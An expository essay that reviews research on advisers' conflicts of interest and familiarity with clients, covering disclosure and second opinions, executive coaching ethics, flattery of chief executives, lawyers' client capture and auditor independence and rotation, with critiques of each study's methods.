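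Clients also use disclosure better when they have something to compare the advice with. Sah and Loewenstein describe an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). People who saw conflicted and unconflicted advice side by side said they would be much less likely to follow the conflicted advice than did people who saw it alone. Robertson found that disclosure improved clients' results when unbiased advisers were also available, and that having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else tested.

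### Why clients don't ask someone else

Sah and Loewenstein cite studies in which second opinions improved breast cancer care and reduced unnecessary surgery. But the clients who most need a second opinion may be reluctant to seek one, especially if they have known their adviser for years.

*Are consumers too trusting?* (2011), by Schwartz, Luce and Ariely, is the best-known study of this problem. In health care claims, which Sah and Loewenstein identify as dental, patients who had been with a provider longer tended to receive treatment that was more expensive but "not necessarily better". In experiments, people recognized when a second opinion would be useful, but were more reluctant to seek one when they thought about their own provider than when they thought about someone else's. This was partly because they wanted to keep the relationship harmonious, even at their own expense.

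The claims result is easy to overstate. Sah and Loewenstein summarize it as patients receiving "unnecessarily expensive treatment" from dentists they had seen for longer, which is a stronger claim than "not necessarily better". An insurance claim records what a dentist did and charged, but not what the dentist believed or said, and it usually can't show whether a patient needed a crown or would have managed with a filling. Dentists might recommend crowns more often to loyal patients because those patients are unlikely to check, or they might recommend crowns equally to everyone and loyal patients might agree more often. Older teeth among long-standing patients could also explain the result, unless the analysis allowed for that.

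Another reason for caution is that concerns about data led journals to retract two other papers Ariely co-wrote. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that one was a 2012 paper on dishonesty and the other a 2002 paper on deadlines, retracted in September 2026. Two more of his papers have received expressions of concern, in which a journal formally warns readers to be careful with the results. Ariely told BuzzFeed News that he had not created the fraudulent data in the 2012 paper, and he has said that he doesn't know how the problems in the 2002 data arose.

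BuzzFeed News also describes a disputed claim that Ariely made to the American broadcaster NPR in 2010, that dentists often disagree about whether an X-ray shows a cavity. He named the insurer Delta Dental as his source, but later retreated from this after the company said it didn't collect such data. The claim was not about long relationships or the cost of treatment.

Problems in other papers don't show that anything is wrong with *Are consumers too trusting?*, and neither Retraction Watch nor BuzzFeed News reports a challenge to it. But that doesn't mean anyone has checked its data. For now, the dental result is best treated as a plausible finding that needs repeating, preferably with claims data that other researchers can examine. The finding that people are reluctant to consult someone else is easier to test again, since that requires only a new experiment.

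In related work with different participants, Sah and Loewenstein found that clients who trusted the original advice more were less likely to pay for a second opinion, even though the advice they had received was no better.

### How a second opinion changes the first

An adviser who knows the client may ask someone else could become more careful, for fear of looking dishonest or incompetent. Or the adviser could feel less responsible for the client, who now has another source of help. Sah and Loewenstein tested both possibilities in four online experiments.

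The client had to estimate how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900. The correct answer was 301. The client saw only nine of the dots and would earn a $5 voucher for an estimate within ten of the correct answer. In the first three experiments, the original adviser knew the exact answer but had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the client's estimate was up to 99 too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The second adviser had no conflict and earned money only if the client was accurate.

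In the first experiment, the second adviser could study the whole grid but did not know the answer. Original advisers who knew the client would get a second opinion overstated the number by an average of 173 dots. Those who had no second adviser, or didn't know about one, overstated it by an average of 105. The advisers who knew were also more likely to say they were trying to maximize their own earnings.

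Clients still made better decisions with two advisers, even though the second opinion made the original advice worse. About 48% of them were accurate, compared with 29% of those who heard only from the adviser with the conflict. Clients with two advisers gave more weight to the second, but the original advice still influenced them.

In another experiment, some clients could pay $2 for a second opinion. Their original advisers exaggerated more, even though the clients might never buy one. They overstated the number of dots by 173, compared with 112 when no second opinion was available. Clients who don't seek a second opinion might therefore get worse advice because others can. In that experiment, 20% of the clients who declined to pay were accurate, about the same as the 21.5% of clients who had no such option. That is mildly reassuring, but the clients who chose to decline may have differed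 from the others.

The next experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. Some second advisers knew the correct answer, while the others saw the grid for only ten seconds.

| Second adviser | Price | Original adviser's overstatement | Clients who paid | Accurate clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | $0.50 | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Knew the answer | $3 | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
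| Saw the grid briefly | $0.50 | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
| Saw the grid briefly | $3 | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

The original advisers overstated least when the second opinion was both good and cheap, presumably because it was likely to expose them. They overstated by 70 dots, compared with 112 and 120 for advisers working alone in the earlier experiments, though a comparison across separate experiments is only suggestive. Clients who bought a poor and expensive second opinion were no more accurate than those who didn't, and ended up with an average of $0.50 instead of $3.43.

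The last experiment added the prospect of future business. The original advisers didn't know the exact answer, and they could earn money for accuracy but more for a large overestimate. When they expected to advise only once, those who knew about a second adviser overstated the number by 70 dots, compared with 46 for those working alone. When they might advise again and the client could leave, the figures were 31 and 37, and the difference was no longer significant. The prospect of future business clearly reduced exaggeration overall, but the evidence that it changed the effect of a second opinion was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

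This may help explain why advisers in the house-price experiment, whose clients couldn't leave, kept exaggerating even though they had the same client for four rounds. If so, repeated contact alone does little to keep advisers honest, and the client's freedom to go elsewhere matters more. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a possibility.

Clients' freedom to leave can also encourage advisers to defer to them, as it seems to do when Norwegian doctors compete for patients who want sick notes. The clients in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment earned money for accuracy, so they had good reason to prefer an honest adviser. But a client who wants a sick note, or wants to hear that the second café will succeed, may leave an adviser for being honest.

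Advisers may also be less willing to exploit a client they know. Sah and Loewenstein cite earlier research in which advisers gave less biased advice to a single client they knew something about, apparently because they felt more empathy. That empathy might restrain a greedy adviser, but it might also make a kind one less willing to deliver bad news.

### Making the remedies work

Disclosure is most likely to help when clients learn about the conflict from someone other than the adviser and have time to decide alone. A bank could send customers a short statement of how its advisers earn money before the first meeting, then let them accept or decline a recommendation online a few days later. Sah and colleagues recommend similar steps, including an impersonal way to say no. The statement would help more if it also named an adviser without that conflict. Without an alternative, the statement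 may only make a client who knows little about investing distrust advice they still need.

A second opinion works best when it is independent, well informed and cheap. A dentist's business partner may not be independent, because they may share the dentist's financial interest. Someone who sees the original recommendation before forming a view may also be swayed by it. The second adviser should therefore get the X-rays or accounts, but not the original adviser's conclusion. Sharing these records would keep some of the benefit of the first adviser's familiarity with the client.

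It is less clear whether the original adviser should know about the second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that keeping it confidential would spare clients the embarrassment of asking and give the original adviser less reason to exaggerate. But if the adviser doesn't expect a second opinion, the prospect of one can't deter bad advice.

Routine checks could avoid much of this problem. If an insurer sent every dental treatment plan above a certain price to an independent dentist, patients wouldn't have to show distrust by asking, and dentists would know that someone was likely to notice unnecessary work. Robertson also favours mandatory or subsidized second opinions, because clients seem to be poor judges of when they need unbiased advice. But the insurer benefits from cheaper treatment, so it shouldn't pay the reviewing dentist more for rejecting plans.

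Both remedies are better suited to conflicts over money than to attachment. The café owner's accountant can disclose his commission, but he is unlikely to disclose that he likes her too much to be objective, and she might trust him more if he did. A second opinion is more promising because the second adviser has no attachment to her. Some researchers wanted a disinterested doctor to estimate how long a patient would live for the same reason. But a stranger can also defer to a client, as the mystery shoppers found with financial advisers. When the owner asks another accountant, or an AI assistant with no memory of her, she should provide the accounts and the facts about the site without saying which answer she hopes to hear.

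## Executive coaches and the people who advise chief executives

An executive coach meets a manager in private, usually over several months, to help them do their job better. In a survey reported by The Miles Group, a coaching firm, chief executives most wanted to improve at delegating, managing conflict, building teams and mentoring. Staff may be afraid to tell a manager who is bad at these things, so candour is much of what a coach offers.

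Coaching differs somewhat from giving advice. The International Coaching Federation's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), a guide to the professional association's code, says coaches should help clients reach their own goals. A coach who wants to recommend a strategy should first make clear that they are now acting as a consultant. Candid coaches therefore often tell the executive what they have noticed, such as a habit of blaming others. There are good reasons for this restraint, but it also gives a timid coach a respectable excuse to keep quiet.

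### Two people to please

Employers usually pay for executive coaching. The International Coaching Federation's *Expectations of ICF Coaches* uses "sponsor" for whoever pays for or arranges the coaching and "client" for the person being coached.

Suppose the café owner now runs a chain and hires a coach for her operations manager. He expects help and privacy, and she expects him to become a better manager. After four sessions, the coach thinks the manager blames his staff for problems he causes himself. If the coach says so, the manager may end the coaching, which the International Coaching Federation says clients must be free to do at any time.

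The owner can also put pressure on the coach. She may ask whether the manager is ready for promotion, and a coach who hopes to work with her other managers has a reason to answer. If the manager suspects that the coach is reporting on him, he will stop admitting mistakes, and the coach will learn less about him however long they work together. The coach may also decide that the real problem is the owner, who keeps overruling the manager in front of his staff. The coach then needs to tell the person who is paying something she won't want to hear.

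Coaches are familiar with these conflicts. *Ethics as Infrastructure*, from NBHWC, a certifying board for health coaches, describes an ethics forum where participants discussed a human resources department asking a coach for confidential information. Harvard Business Review's *What Can Coaches Do for You?* (2009) warns companies not to hire a coach when "the real agenda is to push the executive out", or when the executive can't control the problem.

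A coach can also be more candid when the employer pays, because the coach doesn't depend on the executive for the fee. But this protection is weakest for chief executives. The Miles Group reports that 78% of the chief executives who had received coaching said it was their own idea, not the board's. If a chief executive chooses the coach and approves the bill, the company's sponsorship is mostly a formality, and a coach with few other clients could be at risk of client capture.

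### Why a good relationship doesn't prove honesty

Researchers call the bond between coach and client, and their agreement on goals and tasks, the working alliance. *The relationship between working alliance and client outcomes in coaching* (Graßmann, Schölmerich and Schermuly, 2020) combined 27 samples covering 3,563 coaching processes. The correlation between the alliance and clients' outcomes was 0.41, so the two shared about 17% of their variance. Stronger alliances were also associated with fewer unwanted effects.

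That is a fairly strong association for research of this kind, but most studies of the coaching relationship rely on questionnaires. When the same client rates both the relationship and the results, a general feeling about the coaching can influence both answers. Suppose that each rating, on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, is

rating = √0.41 × *m* + other influences

where *m* is the client's general feeling, measured on the same kind of scale. If the other influences on the two ratings are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings is √0.41 × √0.41, or 0.41. The client's general feeling could therefore produce the whole correlation even if the alliance had no effect on the results. The alliance probably does have some effect, but the correlation alone can't show how much. Success may also improve the relationship, since people tend to like a coach whose help seems to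 be working.

Even a real effect wouldn't show that a good bond makes a coach more honest. One coach might use the operations manager's trust to tell him that he blames his staff unfairly, while another might tell him he is doing splendidly. He could come away from either coach feeling understood and more confident, and rate both highly. To judge the coaches' honesty, researchers would need to compare what each one thought of him with what each one told him.

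*The Working Alliance in Coaching* analysed videos of 31 coaching pairs. The researchers coded behaviour such as agreeing on goals and showing appreciation, then compared it with questionnaires about the relationship. They found no correlation. With only 31 pairs, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a client's rating as a description of what happened in the session.

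### When coaching does harm

Researchers also study the negative effects of coaching, meaning unwanted results caused by the coaching itself. One is the client's dependence on the coach, which and the coach's dependence on fees can reinforce each other. If the operations manager won't make a difficult decision until he has spoken to his coach, his reliance is a problem for him, but it also gives the coach a steady income. He may not see it as a problem, and may rate the alliance very highly. The link between strong alliances and fewer unwanted effects is therefore less reassuring about dependence than about harms that clients readily notice.

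A coach may also fail to recognize a problem. In *The Very Real Dangers of Executive Coaching*, the psychologist Berglas (2002) noted that many coaches were former athletes, lawyers, business academics and consultants, and warned that coaches without psychological training can miss the deeper problems behind an executive's behaviour. For example, a coach might teach an executive to run shorter meetings when the executive's temper comes from untreated depression. This is a practitioner's warning, not a measure of how often it happens. But it suggests that familiarity has limits, since a coach can spend a year with someone and still not know how to interpret what they see.

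The risk may grow as coaching continues. In the Harvard Business Review survey, all but eight of 140 coaches said their focus shifted over time from what they were hired to do. One said the work starts with business and moves on to "bigger issues" such as life purpose. This shift may be what the executive needs, but it can also take coaches beyond their training and beyond what the employer agreed to pay for.

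### Chief executives who ask their friends

Researchers have better evidence on chief executives' other advisers, most of whom aren't coaches. They have recorded who these advisers were and what the company did next.

For *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) surveyed the chief executives of 600 large companies in January 1999 and analysed data on 241 of them. They asked the executives how often they had sought advice on strategy from senior managers at other companies in the past year, who those managers were, and whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. Many of the advisers also completed a survey, and they agreed with the chief executive 94% of the time about whether the two were friends.

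The researchers measured performance by dividing each company's stock market value by its book value (the value of its equity in its accounts) and comparing the result with the industry average. The table shows how often chief executives sought each kind of advice. The last column uses the paper's regression coefficients to estimate how much that frequency differed when performance was one standard deviation lower.

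| Adviser at another company | Average times asked in a year | Difference when performance was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6.7 | +11% |
| Not a friend | 2.3 | −9% |
| Same industry | 6.8 | +31% |
| Different industry | 2.2 | −19% |
| Similar professional background | 5.3 | +7% |
| Different professional background | 3.6 | −5% (not significant) |

The shift towards friends is real but small, at less than one extra conversation a year. Chief executives got most of their advice from friends even when the company was doing well.

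McDonald and Westphal looked at how much each company changed its range of products and its spread across countries over the next two years. Companies changed less if their chief executives had relied more on friends for advice, and more if the executives had asked people who weren't friends. This pattern was stronger in companies that were performing poorly. Asking friends was also associated with worse company performance three or four years later, though not after one or two.

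McDonald and Westphal argue that poor results make chief executives doubt their judgement, so they turn to people who are likely to reassure them. That is plausible, but the study didn't record what any adviser said. Some friends may have hidden their doubts, while others may have sincerely thought the strategy was sound. McDonald and Westphal also point out that friends tend to think alike, so even honest feedback would often confirm what the chief executive already believed. In that case, the chief executive would need an adviser with different beliefs, not a more candid friend.

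The largest shift in the table, towards people in the same industry, also has an innocent explanation. A chief executive with falling sales may want to talk to someone who knows the market. The later decline in performance counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The survey also can't rule out that some chief executives had already decided to keep their strategy and then called people they expected to agree.

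Some of the published figures are puzzling too. The average change in product range was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the measure recorded only the size of a change, a few companies must have changed enormously while almost all the others stayed the same. The measure more likely counted increases as positive and decreases as negative. If so, a company that cut its product range would score lower than one that did nothing, and the result would reflect the direction of change as well as its size. The coefficient for advice from friends also looks too large. Taken literally, it means that a difference of one standard deviation in how often chief executives asked friends for advice goes with a difference of 0.8 in strategic change, nearly three times the standard deviation of that change. The regression may have used a different scale from the summary table, so the result for friends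 is better evidence of a pattern than of its size.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) reports that chief executives of companies with poor results consult internal advisers who are less likely to offer fresh insight. *External Networking*, a study of company boards, found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors they already had ties to. According to *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008), how a company governs its chief executive affects whom they ask for advice, which in turn affects the company's performance.

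### What flatterers admit

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, come closer to measuring candour because, like the hospice researchers, they asked advisers about the gap between what they thought and what they said. They surveyed chief executives of American companies with sales over $100 million and included 451 in their analysis. They also received answers from 3,135 people who might have flattered a chief executive, mostly outside directors and senior managers at other companies.

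One question was how often the person had complimented the chief executive in a way that "slightly exaggerates" the executive's insight on strategy. Another was how often the person had told the chief executive they shared an opinion when they didn't completely share it. Social Science Space reports that people admitted to an average of 3.64 exaggerated compliments in 12 months. The true number could well be higher, since people may forget their flattery or be reluctant to admit it.

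In an interview before the survey, one manager described praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period. Industry conditions had been improving at the time, which might have been the main reason for the recovery, but the manager "didn't mention that". The praise may have been true, but it didn't tell the chief executive what the manager actually thought.

Park and co-authors measured overconfidence by asking chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, then subtracting the average rating their colleagues gave them. They measured strategic change by how much the company's product range and its use of money, including on advertising and research, changed over two years.

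Chief executives with high social standing, such as those with prestigious board seats, received more flattery. Those who were flattered more were more overconfident, and the overconfident ones tended to change strategy less when the company was doing badly. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to be dismissed.

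The link between flattery and overconfidence may partly come from how the researchers measured them. Suppose a colleague tells a chief executive that her judgement is excellent but privately thinks it is average. His exaggeration raises her flattery score, and his low private rating raises her overconfidence score by widening the gap between her rating of herself and her colleagues' rating of her. Both effects occur even if she ignores everything he says. Park's team guarded against part of this problem by adjusting for colleagues' ratings when they predicted strategic change. In another analysis, they adjusted for how overconfident each chief executive had been beforehand.

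Colleagues were asked to count only exaggerated compliments, while chief executives were asked to count compliments in general, yet the two counts agreed closely. Either almost none of the praise was sincere, or some colleagues counted sincere compliments too.

The study's account of why people flatter helps separate familiarity from conflicts of interest. A well-connected chief executive can recommend people for board seats, and Park and colleagues cite research finding that flattery made these recommendations more likely. They also cite evidence that people are less inclined to flatter a powerful executive who is their friend. A friend may therefore be more candid than an ambitious acquaintance, but also more likely to share the chief executive's mistaken view of the company. This could explain why friends might flatter less but still do little to change a failing strategy.

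Some managers flatter their chief executive and then criticize them to journalists, according to later research by Westphal and colleagues described in the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*. Chief executives whose managers admitted doing this tended to get more negative press coverage.

Westphal worked on most of these studies, so it would be valuable for other researchers to repeat them with their own surveys. A coach also wants another contract, not the board seat an ambitious director wants. That may be a weaker temptation to flatter, but these surveys don't show how often coaches flatter their clients.

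### Contracts and permission to challenge

The first safeguard in coaching is an agreement made before the work begins. The International Coaching Federation requires coaches to agree with everyone involved on roles, confidentiality, money and what information they will share. It encourages but doesn't require them to put this in writing. For the operations manager, the most important term would be what the owner can learn about his sessions.

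The International Coaching Federation says many coaches write progress reports with the client and let the client decide who else sees them. This should make it easier for the manager to speak freely, but the owner then gets only an account he has approved. She could instead ask the coach to report only attendance and the agreed goals, and judge the manager's progress from his work. She would learn less from the coach, but the coach would have fewer reasons to tell either of them a convenient story.

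A coach can also ask at the start for permission to challenge the client. They might agree, for example, that the coach will say when an explanation sounds like an excuse, and that the client will answer before changing the subject. A coach who later does this is keeping a promise rather than insulting the client without warning. A user could give an AI assistant a similar instruction. Even with such an agreement, the client can still end the coaching when he doesn't like what he hears, and a coach who admires him may see nothing to challenge. It would help to schedule regular times for criticism in the agreement too, such as the last ten minutes of every third session, so that the coach doesn't have to find the courage each time.

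### What the ethics code leaves out

The International Coaching Federation's current code, which took effect on 1 April 2025, defines conflicts of interest to include personal interests as well as money. According to the federation's guide, a coach with a conflict can work it out with the people involved, seek professional advice, or suspend or end the relationship. Coaches must also disclose that they receive fees for referrals, but they need not disclose the amount. The experiments on disclosure suggest that some clients could feel more pressure to accept a referral if the coach tells them about the fee in person.

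The code contains much less about candour. Members are expected to be courageous in what they say, and coaches must be truthful about their qualifications and services. If the client seems to be getting less value from the coaching, the coach must raise this and may suggest someone else. But unlike the Minnesota rule for lawyers, none of the code's 24 standards requires candid advice. A coach could follow every standard and never tell the operations manager what they think of how he treats his staff. Coaches are meant to help clients think for themselves, so a full duty to give opinions might not suit coaching. A narrower duty to avoid insincere agreement or praise would fit better.

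Enforcement is also limited. The International Coaching Federation can require a coach who breaks the code to get more training or supervision, or take away their membership or credentials. But it describes coaching as unregulated, so a coach who loses a credential can generally keep working.

### Supervision

In supervision, a coach regularly discusses their cases with a more experienced coach. The supervisor has no relationship with the client and nothing to gain from pleasing them, so they may notice what the coach has been avoiding. "You've told me three times that he blames his staff," the supervisor might say. "Have you told him?" The International Coaching Federation suggests supervision for difficulties such as conflicts of interest and a coach's own biases, but its code doesn't require coaches to have it routinely.

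Supervision helps most when a coach is reluctant to speak. It helps less when the coach's judgement is wrong, because the supervisor usually hears only the coach's account. A coach who sincerely believes that the manager's staff are to blame will probably describe the manager as a patient man with a difficult team. The supervisor may also have a conflict of interest if the coach chooses and pays them.

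The International Coaching Federation's guide recommends supervision repeatedly but gives no evidence that it makes coaches more candid with clients. Coaches' reports that supervision helped them wouldn't be enough to show this, for the same reason that clients' ratings don't show whether a coach was honest. Researchers could test it properly by randomly assigning some coaches to supervision and others to a waiting list. After each session, every coach would privately write down the most important thing the client needed to hear. Independent listeners would then check a recording, made with the client's consent, for whether the coach had said it.

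Recordings could also improve supervision. The International Coaching Federation already has mentor coaches, who are separate from supervisors and give feedback on observed or recorded sessions to improve a coach's technique. If the client agreed, a supervisor could listen to one recorded session every few months and form a view of the client before hearing the coach's.

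## Auditors and lawyers with long-standing clients

A supervisor can ask why a coach has kept quiet, but the coach keeps the client. Auditors, who check companies' accounts, work under a stricter rule. In many countries, the person in charge of a large company's audit must hand it over after a fixed number of years, even if the work is excellent. Regulators call this rotation, and it is the best-tested rule that directly targets familiarity with a client. Research on lawyers helps explain how client capture happens even when nobody offers the professional a commission.

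### How a client captures a lawyer

Leicht and Fennell used the term "client capture" in 2001 to describe clients gaining control over the activities, timing and cost of professional work. Gunz and Gunz (2008), in *Client Capture and the Professional Service Firm*, shifted the emphasis to the loss of professional independence, as Gustafsson, Swart and Kinnie (2018) recount in *They are your testimony*.

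The obvious case is a lawyer who can't afford to lose one huge client. But when Gunz and colleagues interviewed 106 Canadian corporate lawyers, they found that some of the pressure came from inside the lawyers' own firms. (Gustafsson and colleagues give the number of lawyers as 30, which was the size of an earlier pilot.)

Dinovitzer, Gunz and Gunz summarize their main findings in a later article, *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Legal Practice* (2015). They asked each lawyer to work through an invented case. In the partners' version, a manager at a major corporate client wants a legal assurance about a promise from one of the corporation's customers. The lawyer has known the manager for a long time, and she is under great pressure to close the deal tomorrow. The lawyer thinks the assurance would expose the corporation to too much risk. Smith, the partner who looks after this client,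 isn't worried about the legal problem. He tells the lawyer to meet the deadline, put a note on file, and tell the client that nothing in law prevents the deal.

The researchers identified four forms of capture from the answers. The examples in the table apply them to this case.

| Form of capture | How the pressure reaches the lawyer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | From the client | The lawyer gives the assurance for fear of losing the manager's goodwill |
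| Indirect | From a colleague who wants to keep the client | The lawyer gives it because Smith insists |
| Serial | Through a colleague who passes on the client's instructions | A tax specialist never meets the manager and hears only Smith's account |
| Misdirected | From confusing a manager with the company | The lawyer helps the manager close her deal, although the corporation bears the risk |

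Most of the lawyers treated the manager as the client. Only about a quarter saw a need to take the problem to someone more senior at the corporation, and almost all of these were experienced. One senior partner explained serial capture by saying "you're gone" if you are a specialist who works for only one or two colleagues and you refuse what they want.

The lawyers who relied mainly on the law and their own opinion, and less on experience or colleagues, were the most willing to do as the client wished. They seemed to think that once they had settled the legal question, the remaining risk was a business matter for the client. That view of a lawyer's job is defensible, but it leaves open whether the manager had the authority to accept the risk for the whole corporation.

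Interviews like these probably understate capture, because few people will tell a researcher that they would give in. Dinovitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against drawing statistical conclusions from a small sample. They also didn't compare new clients with old ones. Lawyers who went along with the client often talked about strong relationships, and one said that "practically all of my clients are my friends". But they also talked about commercial pressure, so we can't tell from their answers whether attachment or dependence mattered more.

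### Clients who help choose the partners

A law firm's partners own it and share its profits, so becoming a partner is the main goal of many lawyers' careers. Gustafsson and colleagues conducted 50 interviews with partnership candidates, senior partners and personnel managers at seven British law firms. They found that clients had a good deal of influence over who became a partner.

Some firms asked candidates for a list of clients who could give references, and candidates chose those likely to praise them. A partner whose client had been unhappy with a candidate could object to the promotion. Occasionally an important client told the firm directly whom to promote. Candidates also had to write a business case setting out the clients they had brought in and the work they expected to win. One lawyer met the firm's other requirements but was turned down for lack of a business case. Another said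 that five or six better-qualified colleagues weren't being put forward, because the firm wanted someone who could bring in business.

The firms encouraged lawyers to start building client relationships early. Even a lawyer with one year's experience might befriend junior staff at a client company, hoping they would later be senior enough to send work. Attachment and dependence therefore grow together over a career, and the lawyer may find it hard to separate friendship from business interest.

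None of the candidates suggested that this influence might be a problem. Some of it is reasonable, since a client knows whether a lawyer answers questions clearly and meets deadlines. The interviews by Gustafsson and colleagues show how lawyers come to depend on clients, but the study didn't examine any legal advice, so it can't show how often lawyers defer to them. Still, a lawyer who expects to need a client's reference soon has a reason to avoid arguing with that client. A firm could partly correct for this by asking every candidate for an example of advice they gave that a client didn't want to hear.

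### Who pays the auditor

Investors and lenders need to know whether a company's accounts are accurate, so the law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants check them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that auditors are hired, paid and sometimes fired by the organizations they audit, not by the people they are supposed to protect.

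Suppose the café owner's chain has grown large enough to need an audit, and a bank will use the audited accounts to decide whether to lend it money. If the auditor lets her overstate the summer profits, she gets the loan and the bank takes the risk. Bad advice from a doctor or a coach usually harms the client, but a client may benefit from a bad audit, at least for a while, and so has little reason to complain.

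*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes several ways American auditors depended on the companies they audited. Companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Auditors often hoped to work for their clients one day. They also sold clients consulting and other services, which by 1999 brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

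A large firm can survive losing one client, but the loss may damage the career of the partner responsible for that client. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits. Dinovitzer and colleagues note that Enron may not have mattered much to Andersen's finances, but the success of David Duncan, the partner who ran the audit, depended entirely on it. Measuring how much a firm depends on a client can therefore miss how much the person making the judgement depends on that client.

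Auditors may overestimate the danger of saying no to a client. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* asked experienced auditors to recall disagreements with clients, and reports that in most cases where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship was unaffected or became stronger. These were the auditors' own recollections, and people may remember the arguments they won more fondly than their clients do. Still, this is some evidence that a client can respect an auditor for holding firm.

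### Bias that grows a year at a time

Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors think auditors who approve bad accounts usually don't realise they are doing so. In what they call "moral seduction", pressures build up so gradually that professionals don't notice their judgement changing.

They describe how this might happen over four years. The café chain might sell gift cards and count some of the money as income before customers have used them. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline case pass. In the second, the owner goes slightly further, and objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the owner will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the owner are both hiding what they did.

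Each step toward going along with a client is small, and honesty becomes harder every year because there is more to admit. Auditors who object also face the consequences immediately, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and may be years away. If auditors don't think they are doing anything wrong, harsher penalties for fraud won't help much. Internal checks can also fail. Andersen had a group of experts to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

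This account is a theory built on psychological research, and the four-year story is a hypothesis, not a record of what happened at Andersen. The account was controversial at the time. Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk.

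Experiments support the part about sincerity. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounting choices, compared with 21% for the second. The auditors had recently left Andersen after its collapse, and their consent form mentioned auditor bias, so they had good reason to be careful.

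The same experiment tested a possible remedy. Auditors normally accept or reject figures that a company has prepared, and people may be more willing to approve a biased figure than to produce one. Some participants therefore had to work out their own answer before judging the company's, but this made no significant difference. The result suggests that writing down an independent view first may not be enough, though an answer worked out on paper is easier to disregard than a signed record that a colleague will read.

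A second experiment measured what advisers privately believed, separately from what they were willing to tell clients. Members of the public played buyers and sellers of an invented company, or agents advising them. The agents also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the value chosen by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Even so, sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Paying agents a fixed fee instead of a share of their client's gains didn't significantly change these private estimates. The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but thought it had moved them by less than $1 million.

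The third experiment tried to measure the effect of a personal relationship. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The differences weren't significant, but a few minutes of contact is too unlike a ten-year relationship to reveal much about the effects of long familiarity. The experiments do show that simply working for someone can change what an adviser believes, before attachment has had time to develop.

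### Auditors who see themselves in the client

Some auditors come to feel that they belong to the company they audit, which psychologists call identification. An auditor who says "we had a good year" about a client may be identifying with it. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more strongly with their profession, were less likely to do so. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) reported results in line with the same theory from 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms.

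An auditor can care about a client without identifying with it. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that commitment to a client was associated with greater objectivity, and identification with less. An auditor committed to the café chain might insist on correcting its accounts because she wants it to survive, while one who identifies with it may feel the correction as a criticism of herself. The finding fits the possibility that attachment sometimes makes an adviser more candid, although a survey can't establish causation.

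Auditors can also identify with a client without a long relationship. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* describes two experiments in which auditors had no history with the client. Those who shared the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting, unless the researchers had made them more conscious of their identity as professionals. These results raise a problem for rotation, because the new auditor can quickly become as partial as the old one. They also suggest adding a simple step, reminding auditors whom they are working for just before they make a difficult decision.

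### Whether audits get worse over time

Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with companies that weren't. Fraud was more likely in the first three years with an audit firm, and they found no evidence that it was more likely after many years. If moral seduction were the main cause of bad audits, we would expect the worst failures to come late in the relationship instead.

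A new auditor may not know where to look. It takes time to learn, for example, that a café chain's stock records are unreliable or that one branch manager always reports late. According to the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*, audits are more likely to receive lower ratings in internal assessments during an auditor's first year with a client, and the ratings improve significantly afterwards.

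New auditors may also be easier to persuade. *Clients' Expectations on Audit Judgments* surveyed 124 accountants in senior finance and management jobs at companies. Those whose companies had newer auditors were somewhat more likely to think they could win an argument with them. The survey measured the clients' confidence, not what the auditors would have done, but the result is the opposite of what the familiarity theory predicts.

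There is a serious problem with comparing short and long relationships, however. Imagine 100 troubled companies that change auditor every three years, and 100 stable ones that keep theirs for 15. Each year, 10% of the troubled companies and 2% of the stable ones misreport their profits, however long they have had their auditor. If the changes are spread evenly, auditors in their first three years have all 100 troubled companies and 20 stable ones:

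(10 + 0.4) / 120 = 8.7%

In later years, auditors have only the 80 stable companies left, and 2% of those misreport. Misreporting therefore looks more than four times as common in short relationships, even though no company changes as its relationship with the auditor gets longer.

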